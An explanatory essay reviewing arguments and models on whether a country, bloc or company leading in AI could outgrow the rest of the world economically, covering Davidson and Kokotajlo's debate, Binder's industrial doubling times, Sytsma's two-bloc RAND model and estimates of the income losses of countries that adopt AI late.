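Davidson gives four reasons why they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might hold the bloc together. AI might help its members make binding promises not to split. A single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. He finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most convincing.

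This objection therefore matters more for a bloc than for a single country, and a bloc is the actor that could most easily start with a majority. Even a single country might be less secure than Davidson suggests. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end that need. Whoever owned the machines might then see little reason to share the gains with the rest of the country.

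Taking the four objections together, Davidson thinks the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it tried hard enough to contain its technology. He's unsure whether the spread of that technology would keep the United States, or a bloc around it, below 90% of world output.

### How fast followers could copy

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the leader would need much less deliberate effort. In an exchange with Davidson in the comments on the piece, he argued that copying happens at human speed. If China's economy were developing at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere would still take about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product, understand it and build their own. By then the product would be obsolete. Spying would get harder too, because AIs would hold the secrets that people hold today.

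He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the world if it entered an intelligence explosion far enough ahead. He was confident that a lead of years would be enough and thought months might be. His example was Israel with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Israel could sell software, drugs and films to the rest of the world and spend the income on minerals and equipment to build a robot economy.

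Davidson replied that faster growth also speeds up diffusion, since companies ship products and adopt new technology faster. Copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. If AI makes invention 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much.

Kokotajlo had been imagining followers that relied on human engineers, or on AI far behind the leader's, while Davidson had been imagining followers with capable AI of their own, perhaps because American and Chinese companies both sold theirs in Europe. Kokotajlo agreed that diffusion might be almost 100 times as fast if countries such as Germany and Brazil also had superintelligent AI. They differ on whether followers will have comparable AI while there is still time to use it.

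Kokotajlo and Davidson each have a reasonable case. Kokotajlo pointed out that when algorithms are improving 100 times as fast as normal in *AI 2027*, a project six months behind still has AI worse than the best human researchers. Davidson granted that a gap this large could make copying too slow. He estimated that it might be like the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. But software progress must eventually slow, and followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories were still years from transforming the economy at that point, the followers could catch up.

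So the effect of a lead in AI depends on both how long it lasts and how fast industry can grow. Suppose a leader keeps its AI to itself for six months, during which its industry grows and everyone else's stays the same size. The table shows the leader's share of world output at the end of the six months if it starts with 25% or 0.5%.

| Time for the leader's industry to double | Starts with 25% | Starts with 0.5% |
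|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32% | 0.7% |
| 3 months | 57% | 2% |
| 1 month | 96% | 24% |

A large country would pass half of world output if its industry doubled every three months. The small one would have to double its industry about every 24 days. This calculation favors the leader by assuming that its whole economy starts growing this fast at once, but works against it by ignoring any earlier growth and the possibility that the leader would sabotage its rivals to extend its six-month lead. Davidson thought sabotage was probably Kokotajlo's best argument.

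Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with AI growth, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful industrial capacity when its rivals caught up. He gave a chance of more than 5% but less than 50% that superintelligent AIs could develop and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months. Davidson agreed that a leader could win if industry grew that quickly, but was less confident that it would.

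They also disagreed about what suppliers would do. ASML might demand a large share of the profits and, if the leader refused, wait six months and sell to its rival. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could avoid this by buying the company, stealing its data or dealing with its suppliers. Davidson doubted that theft would work, since much of ASML's knowledge is on isolated computers or in people's heads. Even with the right suppliers, building equivalent machines would take many months, which is a long time if the lead is only six months.

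Evidence from 2026 partly supports Davidson's picture of several countries with capable AI. China's best public models are months behind America's, and at least two American companies appear close together. But Kokotajlo's argument concerns a lag of about the same length during a period of much faster AI progress, so current lags can't settle the question.

### How fast factories could multiply

Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast industry could grow. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery goes into making more steel, power stations and machines. From these figures, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work and nobody consumed any of the output.

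This rate is much higher than today's growth rate mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They have little reason to build many more factories, because there would be nobody to work in them. Robots could do that work at fairly low cost. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing a worker paid $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical account, works out how different assumptions change the result:

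| Assumptions, each added to the one before | Plants staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Plants running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers cost nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| They have realistic costs | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels cost more | 12 months | 7 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 14 months | 9 months |
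| People consume some of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

These are doubling times for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Real economies make a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools, so they would have to shift toward heavy industry first. In Binder's model of that shift, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A leader using existing methods would therefore get very little industrial growth from the first six months of full automation.

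The estimates leave out new technology, so growth could be considerably faster. Binder separately examined a solar power system designed to reproduce itself quickly, allowing for decades of engineering advances, and found that it could double in ten days to about a month, so energy alone doesn't rule out the monthly doublings in the earlier table. Chips, robots and other complicated machines could take longer, and somebody would have to develop the new technology first.

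*The industrial explosion* also predicts that industry will accelerate later and more slowly than AI software, partly because robots improve less quickly, with efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years. A doubling time of about a year seems a much safer assumption for the start of an industrial boom than a month. This favours Davidson's view over Kokotajlo's, unless the leader's AI can invent much better factories almost immediately.

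A country could also pull ahead by consuming less. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large economies that could each grow at 80% a year, compounded continuously. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years, and about 55 times as much after ten. This requires neither secrecy nor a lead in AI, so it may be one way for a country without the best AI to win the industrial race. It would favour governments that could hold down consumption for years. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian governments could do this.

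### One company against everyone else

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate AI research might get one by using its better software to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, so a company with this monopoly would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour.

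It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its machines, buildings and infrastructure. World output is about $100 trillion a year and physical capital is worth about four times that, so everyone else would have roughly $400 trillion. No company could buy so much. Instead, it would have to start with a smaller amount that could reproduce itself. In Davidson's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with:

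$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

After nine months, the company has only $8 trillion if its capital doubles every three months, and $1.7 trillion if it doubles every year. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI becomes able to do all human work, so he bet against the company.

He later decided that he had measured the company's lead from too early a point. A rival that matched the company's AI halfway through a software intelligence explosion would soon fall behind again. He puts more weight on how much industry the company can build between the end of its own software explosion and the end of its rival's. By then the company would have far better AI than at the start and more experience experimenting with robots, so he now thinks very short doubling times are more plausible.

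Even so, Davidson would bet against the company. In a reply to a comment on the piece, he called a nine-month lead generous and said starting with $1 trillion was too high. He thought a more plausible case might begin with $250 billion, a six-month lead and a doubling time of about a month that keeps getting shorter. To reach $400 trillion, the company would need 10.6 doublings in those six months, or one every 17 days on average. Fewer could be enough if the rest of the world used much of its own capital for things other than growth, which it almost certainly would.

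A company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. It would be operating inside a country whose government would have strong reason to stop it, since so much industry could be turned to military use. A company could, however, avoid helping its rivals more easily than a country could, because its managers can refuse any sale, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of separate firms.

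### Making a temporary lead permanent

A country that outgrew the others wouldn't necessarily stay ahead. Its technology would eventually approach physical limits, and its rivals could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leading country could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody yet controls, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

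Suppose a country holds a quarter of the Earth's resources but produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once other countries have the same technology, its share should drift back towards a quarter. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime, the Earth's resources hardly matter, and it keeps about 90% of output even after the others catch up.

In this example, the country takes the same share of space as it already has of output, so it keeps its lead but doesn't increase it. Its lead could grow if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, perhaps because early claims made later ones easier to win. Davidson leaves open whether that would happen. Other countries might anticipate this and resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence. The leader would also have to reach and use these resources before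 its advantage ended.

Economic dominance would not automatically give a country complete control of the Earth. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but replied that a country with most of the resources in space would control humanity's long-term future even if it never controlled Russia or North Korea.

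He also thought that a big enough economic lead would give a country the technology to disarm a nuclear rival. At today's rate of growth, an economy takes roughly 30 years to double, so a country with twice its rival's output might have technology about 30 years ahead. Forethought discusses whether that would be enough for military dominance. The 30-year estimate depends on technology keeping pace with total output, which it might not do if the leader has simply built more of the same factories. It's also hard to know whether a 30-year lead would let a country find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire one, and a leader that was wrong about this could lose its cities.

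## A two-bloc model of when gaps close and when they widen

Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world depends on whether followers can copy technology faster than the leader builds on it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), mathematically models this contest between two economies, or two blocs of allied economies.

Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage until nothing the follower can do restores the balance soon enough to matter. Whether a lead is decisive depends more on its direction than its size, so a 10% lead that feeds its own growth qualifies, while a tenfold lead that is shrinking does not. The term refers to income, not military power.

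### Three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- **Technology (Δx)** is how productive each bloc's technology makes a unit of labour, human or AI.
- **Deployment (Δz)** is how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- **Hardware (Δh)** is each bloc's stock of chips, data centres and power for running AI.

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. Zero means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

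change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts three months to two years before fading. After that, whether the gaps close or widen depends on the feedback between them.

Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years as the follower catches up. If λx is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger, as might happen if better AI sped up AI research. The gaps also affect one another. A bloc learns how to improve AI by running it at scale (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income (Δy is the income gap) pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term holds deployment back when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware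 lead.

λx combines two opposing forces, because self-improvement widens the gap and diffusion narrows it. A negative λx therefore doesn't mean that AI can't improve itself. It could also mean that the follower gets hold of the improvements quickly. Gan's model keeps these forces separate.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories and offices, which accounts for 30% of output in the model. When investment is fast, capital adjusts at once, and a bloc with ten times the productivity of the other has ten times the income. When investment is slow, its income is at first only five times as high (10^0.7), and the rest of the gap appears over many years.

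Sytsma combines the two speeds of investment with ample or scarce hardware to get four cases:

| Hardware | Investment | Gaps close if |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | Fast | λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ |
| Ample | Slow | The same |
| Scarce | Fast | λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx(λh + μ) > βμ |
| Scarce | Slow | The same |

Sytsma's conditions for the last case are more complicated, but they reduce to the same threshold. Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

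### Deriving the test

With ample hardware and the head start over, two equations determine whether the gaps close:

change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

Suppose both gaps grow at the same proportional rate, s, so that each changes by s times its own size. Then:

(s − λx)Δx = βΔz

(s − λz)Δz = ρΔx

Multiplying these together and cancelling the gaps gives:

(s − λx)(s − λz) = βρ

This quadratic has two solutions for s, whose sum is λx + λz and whose product is λxλz − βρ. Any starting gap is a mixture of two patterns, each growing at one of these two rates, so the gaps close only if both rates are negative. That requires a negative sum and a positive product, which gives the test in the table.

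When both λs are negative, the test is simple to interpret. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ ÷ |λz|, which can sustain a technology gap of βρ ÷ (λxλz). The lead shrinks each time around the loop if that last value is less than 1 and grows if it is more than 1, much like the number of neutrons in Yudkowsky's uranium pile.

Sytsma assumes that deployment gaps tend to close, so λz is negative. If technology is self-reinforcing, λx is positive, so λxλz is negative and always fails the condition that it exceed βρ. This is true however weak the self-reinforcement is, so a technology gap that grows by 1% of itself each year counts as decisive, just as one that grows by 50% does.

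Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of numbers. "Scaling wall" represents a world where AI progress stalls and leads fade. In "stable gap", a moderate lead persists. "Development flywheel" has very strong feedback between using AI and improving it, and "intelligence explosion" has self-reinforcing technology. The table applies both product tests to each:

| Parameter set | λxλz | βρ | λx(λh + μ) | βμ |
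|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The scaling wall scenario passes the test easily. The development flywheel scenario fails it by a factor of 20, even though its technology gap would close by itself and its AI is no more productive than a person. With ample hardware, the follower would have to copy fast enough to halve the technology gap every two months to keep the gaps from widening.

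### A brake that can become a moat

Stable gap also fails the test for ample hardware. With enough chips, the leader's lead would widen at about 13% a year in log terms. The lead stays bounded in Sytsma's simulation because the leader runs short of hardware.

Once the deployment lead exceeds the hardware lead, wanting to use more AI no longer helps the leader, which can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run. The loop then passes through income and hardware. Better technology raises income, income buys chips, and the chips allow more use and more learning. The derivation is the same as before, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. (The extra μ is there because hardware raises income, which pays for still more hardware.)

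In stable gap, this loop is weak enough for the gaps to close, at 0.015 against 0.010. But they take over 30 years to halve, so the lead looks almost permanent in a 20-year simulation. The result is also fairly close to the threshold. If μ rose from 0.05 to 0.065, meaning the leader put somewhat more of its extra income into hardware, the gaps would widen instead.

A hardware shortage also slows the development flywheel but doesn't stop it. Deployment outgrows the available hardware almost immediately, and the growth rate of the log gap falls from 70% a year to about 15%. The leader then pulls away mainly because it can afford more chips. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, since the same shortage that slows the leader keeps out a poorer follower.

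### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. A run counts as extreme if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, below 100-fold | Gaps reach 100-fold |
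|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes how often gaps close. In the equations, the head start isn't part of the test for whether a gap closes, and it affects only how far apart the blocs are when the feedback becomes dominant.

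Sytsma counts every run with a widening gap as a decisive economic advantage, even if the gap stays below 100-fold. In the runs that stay below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A gap of that size could exist between the United States and Britain without anyone calling it dominance, so the 100-fold results are a better guide to what most people would consider decisive.

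Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 96% have self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 depend on the hardware moat, and only two on the development flywheel alone, because deployment usually reaches the hardware limit first. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 without it. The fastest runs take about three years.

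### How much the ranges determine

The percentages in the table depend on the ranges, above all the one for λx. Sytsma doesn't claim that there is a 39–62% chance of one bloc ending up 100 times as rich as another.

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values mean that technology is self-reinforcing, so it is self-reinforcing by assumption in 62.5% of runs (0.50/0.80), and all of these must fail the test. The ranges alone imply that the gaps would close in about 5% of runs if hardware were always ample and about 20% if it were always scarce. The reported figures are 20–24%, so scarce hardware seems to account for most of the convergence.

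It is more informative to separate the two kinds of run. About 2,500 of the 4,000 should have a positive λx, and 1,942 of those reach a 100-fold gap, or 78%. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 do, or about 5%. Readers can then supply their own probability that technology will be self-reinforcing:

| Probability of self-reinforcing technology | Implied share reaching 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
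| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

Even these figures depend on Sytsma's other ranges, some of which are based on little evidence. Sytsma took the limits on deployment from the spread of smartphones, and those on hardware from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres, but found no historical precedent for β or ρ, so both run from 0 to 1.

The lower limit for λx, −0.30, comes from research on how quickly technical knowledge goes out of date, and it means the technology gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve. AI developers seem to copy one another much faster. In Gan's model, leaks alone close 10.6% of the gap each month, which would halve it in under seven months. Gan measures capability differently, and technology might spread more slowly through a whole economy than between laboratories. But if Sytsma's range extended down to Gan's rate, only 28% of runs would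 have self-reinforcing technology, and the share reaching 100-fold would fall from about half to roughly a quarter.

The upper limit has a different problem. Sytsma starts with Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software, then assumes that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. By this calculation, the gap would widen by about 0.5 a year. In the equation, however, λx is multiplied by the gap. The calculation and the equation agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it's seven times as good, the gap widens about twice as fast in the equation as in the calculation.

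Sytsma also drew each parameter independently, though some of them probably move together. A company that sells its AI everywhere learns more from its use (a higher β), but also gives rivals more outputs to distil (a lower λx). Independent draws therefore include many cases in which the leader learns a lot from use while rivals get few outputs to distil.

### Where the equations break down

Because the model is linear, an unstable gap never stops growing. Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's income and the log gap grows by 20% a year, compounded continuously. The income ratio passes 100 after nine and a half years. After 20 years, it is about 27 quadrillion, which has no economic meaning. Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up at large gaps would keep the gap finite, though still very large.

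*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why a ceiling can change the conclusion more than that. If a performance measure has an upper bound, the best-funded model approaches it first, but a model trained on a fixed budget gets there later as hardware and algorithms improve, so the gap eventually closes. This objection is stronger for the technology gap than for the income gap, because income has no obvious ceiling. A leader might keep its advantage in factories and chips long after the follower had equally good AI.

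The model also doesn't measure how far behind the follower is in time. A 100-fold gap is about 6.6 doublings, which is a lag of 6.6 years if income doubles every year but less than seven months if it doubles every month. A follower could therefore lose badly on Sytsma's measure and still be only months behind.

The model also simplifies by keeping its coefficients fixed. If copying stays at human speed while AI speeds up invention, as Kokotajlo argued to Davidson, λx would rise during takeoff, and a system that passed the test at first could later fail it. If followers had good AI of their own, λx might hardly change.

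In Sytsma's model, chips help the leader improve its technology only by letting it use more AI and learn from that use. But AI companies spend most of their computing power on research experiments, so the model probably understates how much self-improving AI depends on chips, and therefore how much a chip shortage could slow it.

Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that while people still do much of the work, additional AI adds less to output, which weakens every loop that passes through deployment. If AI supplied half of the effective labour, a deployment gap would have about half its usual effect. Halving βρ in the development flywheel would still leave it ten times too large to pass the test, so the assumption matters much more in borderline cases.

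The absence of other countries is more serious. With only two blocs, nobody can form an alliance against the leader, sell chips to both sides, or change sides. The model also leaves out AI accidents and loss of control. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that such accidents could decide who comes out ahead, because a country that copes well with repeated AI failures might outperform one that won the initial race. None of Sytsma's three gaps would capture that advantage.

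Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the model, but others question the belief that whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* considers American strategy too dependent on that belief. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, and might fail. Sytsma's model partly allows for this by separating technology from deployment, so a country that couldn't put its AI to use would have a ρ near zero. But if ρ is well above zero, the model treats the conversion as automatic and leaves out the political and institutional failures that CNAS has in mind.

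In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race based on this belief would endanger the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient instead. A widening gap in Sytsma's model doesn't refute them, because the model leaves out war and sabotage, the main dangers of a race.

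### What a follower could do

Sytsma tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy kept the income gap below 100-fold in runs that would otherwise have reached it:

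| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

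Sytsma concludes that policies aimed at chips and deployment come too late once technology is reinforcing itself. But the low success rates mostly reflect Sytsma's choice of a small policy effect relative to the self-reinforcement it had to overcome. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx are spread evenly up to 0.50, so this makes 12% of them negative, close to the 11.5% success rate. Medium and weak denial lower λx by 0.04 and 0.02, which makes 8% and 4% negative, and their success rates are 6.2% and 3.0%. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better, but the model can't show whether such a policy exists.

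The 92.8% is shaky for another reason, since it comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The evidence gives this some support when technology is self-reinforcing, since strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower begins early enough. It suggests the opposite when technology is not self-reinforcing, because strong denial then works about equally well across the earlier starting points, while moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate.

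It isn't clear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The closest real policy is America's restriction of chip sales to China, which a leader imposed on a follower. A bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would need control of something the rival couldn't replace, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. A two-bloc model can't address whether a third country such as the Netherlands would cooperate.

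### Which bloc the model favours

Sytsma's equations show which kinds of head start matter most, but they don't predict who will lead. The leader is whichever bloc starts ahead, and nothing in the equations is specific to America or China.

In the development flywheel, once hardware is scarce, the eventual size of the gaps is proportional to Δx + 3.5Δh, so a lead in hardware counts 3.5 times as much as an equal lead in technology. A bloc with slightly worse AI but many more chips might overtake its rival, though Sytsma didn't design the equations for a change of leader. In the intelligence explosion set, hardware grows quickly enough that it never limits deployment, so an extra lead in hardware doesn't affect the technology gap.

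Sytsma's essay applies this reasoning to China, which could gain an economic lead without the best AI through its ability to build infrastructure and spread technology. Restricting its access to frontier models might then not be enough to keep America ahead. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to American models, but the gap in chips remained.

The hardware route currently favours America. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. It's harder to say who leads in deployment. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, depending on who was surveyed and what counted as adoption.

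The spending figures also allow a rough check on the hardware moat. $650 billion is about 2.1% of American output, or a μ of about 0.021 on Sytsma's scale. With λx and λh in the middle of their negative ranges, the gaps would close at that level of spending even if β were at its maximum of 1. At 10% of output, the wartime level that is Sytsma's upper limit, the gaps would widen if β were above 0.2. So the moat probably requires much heavier investment than today's, unless AI companies learn more from deployment than Sytsma allows or their technology leaks more slowly than average.

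That check applies only once hardware is scarce. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China, so in Sytsma's equations its lead in deployment could grow to nearly sevenfold before hardware limited it. The United States could get far ahead in that time, even if the gaps later began to close.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reaches a different result with a simulation of America and China. In it, America keeps a stable lead in output while AI mainly helps people work. Once AI agents start producing on their own, growth depends more on how many agents a country has and how capable they are. Both are rising quickly in China, so it begins to catch up. That forecast depends on China having enough chips to run its agents. It would need to get far more out of each chip than America does, or build many more of its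 own.

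## Countries that adopt late

Both of Sytsma's blocs develop AI. Most countries don't, and their outcome depends largely on how soon they can put AI developed elsewhere to productive use. Even if every country gets access on the same day, farms, factories and offices in some could take decades longer than those in others to change how they work.

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates the harm such a delay would do. In its central scenario, AI transforms the leading economies over 15 years, and the same change reaches developing countries ten years later. After 25 years, average incomes in developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. The calculation counts China as a leading economy and covers the 5.4 billion people in other low- and middle-income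 countries.

### From automated tasks to faster growth

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the equations. An economy has to perform a long list of tasks, such as driving trucks and filing taxes. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest. With K units of machinery and L workers whose productivity is A, output is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

If f is 0.4, the country spreads its machines over 40% of the tasks and its workers over the other 60%. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by only 32%, because people still have to do everything else. If f is 0.9, it raises output by 87%. Once machines do every task, doubling them doubles output, and growth depends on how much the country invests:

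growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of machinery − depreciation

Latham-Proença takes the 18% annual growth figure from a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their example, the economy invests 56% of its output, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, and a tenth of the machinery wears out annually (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18). With an investment share of 25% and depreciation of 5%, each dollar of machinery would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth. At 18%, output doubles in just under four years, much slower than the roughly one year Binder estimates for a fully automated economy.

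The automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while few tasks are cheap to automate, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest are left. Latham-Proença allows a few years for research and software and roughly another decade for power stations, factories, regulation and company reorganisation, for a total of 15 years. Growth in the leading economies climbs from 2% to 18% over that period.

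### Where the ten-year delay comes from

In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves money. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, the employer in Lilongwe has to wait nearly 14 years for it to fall to $2,000.

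Wages alone exaggerate the difference, because workers in poor countries often produce less per year with the equipment they have. If the robot did the work of three people in Lilongwe, the wait would be about nine years. On the other hand, machines can cost more to use in poor countries, where loans are expensive, the electricity supply is unreliable and engineers are scarce. Latham-Proença combines all of this into a single ratio of machine costs to labour costs:

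delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(how many times less favourable the ratio is)

A country with a ratio ten times less favourable has to wait for 3.3 more halvings, which takes about ten years if each halving takes three years.

The formula leaves out another reason for delay. Poor countries get a larger share of their output from farming and mining, while rich ones get more from banking, law, software and other work that AI can do without a robot. The first wave of automation can therefore affect a larger share of the economy in rich countries.

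### A worked case

The calculation compares two futures for the same developing countries. In one, AI speeds up their growth immediately. In the other, the same boost arrives ten years late. By the end of the transition, the boost is 16 percentage points a year (18% minus the original 2%). Once both paths have the full boost, the ratio between their incomes is:

gap = e^(boost × delay) = e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

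Working through the equations year by year shows how the gap develops:

| Year | Boost without delay | Boost with delay | Gap in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 points | 0 | 1.04 times |
| 10 | 10.2 points | 0 | 1.4 times |
| 15 | 16 points | 2.4 points | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 16 points | 10.2 points | 4.4 times |
| 25 | 16 points | 16 points | 5.0 times |

The delay is ten years throughout, and most of the gap opens in the second decade.

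Developing countries still gain a great deal from AI in this scenario, even though they adopt it late. Their average income starts at $4,200 a year and would reach about $7,800 after 25 years without AI, if it kept growing at 2.5%. It reaches about $22,000 with delayed AI and about $108,000 with immediate AI, so late adopters end up with a fifth of the income they could have had. They also fall further behind rich countries, as the ratio between rich and poor incomes grows about 4.4-fold in 25 years.

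After year 25, the two paths grow equally fast, so the gap stays at about fivefold. It would close if the boost were temporary, because late adopters would still be booming after the early adopters' boom had ended. It would keep widening if growth accelerated indefinitely. Developing countries could also grow faster than the leaders if growth came to depend mainly on ideas that anyone can copy, but Coefficient Giving doubts this because so much of the gain during the transition comes from expensive machines.

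### Which assumptions drive the result

Since the boost and the delay multiply each other inside an exponential, modest changes to either have a large effect on the eventual gap:

| Assumption changed | Eventual gap | Income with delay, as a share of income without |
|---|---|---|
| None (central scenario) | 5.0 times | 20% |
| AI automates 75% of the remaining human tasks | 2.7 times | 36% |
| AI automates 50% of them | 1.8 times | 57% |
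| Full automation gives 10% growth | 2.2 times | 45% |
| Full automation gives 30% growth | 16 times | 6% |
| The delay is 5 years | 2.2 times | 45% |
| The delay is 20 years | 25 times | 4% |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for AI. Latham-Proença has no estimate of how many tasks AI will automate, and calls the central result "too fragile for a literal bet". Coefficient Giving also cites much lower growth forecasts. In a scenario of rapid AI progress from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts expected growth of about 5% a year in 2050, and economists expected less. If growth rose from 2% to 5%, a ten-year delay would leave developing countries with about 74% of the income they could have had, which is a serious loss but much smaller than four-fifths.

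If the transition took 30 years instead of 15 and the delay stayed the same, the gap would open more slowly but reach the same size. But both the transition and the delay depend on how quickly machines get cheaper. If costs fell twice as fast, the transition would shrink to seven and a half years and the delay to five, and the eventual gap would be 2.2 instead of 5.0. A faster takeoff could therefore leave less inequality between countries, provided it didn't also raise the final growth rate. This wouldn't hold if the main cause of delay were something like poor schools or a weak power grid, which cheaper robots might do little to fix.

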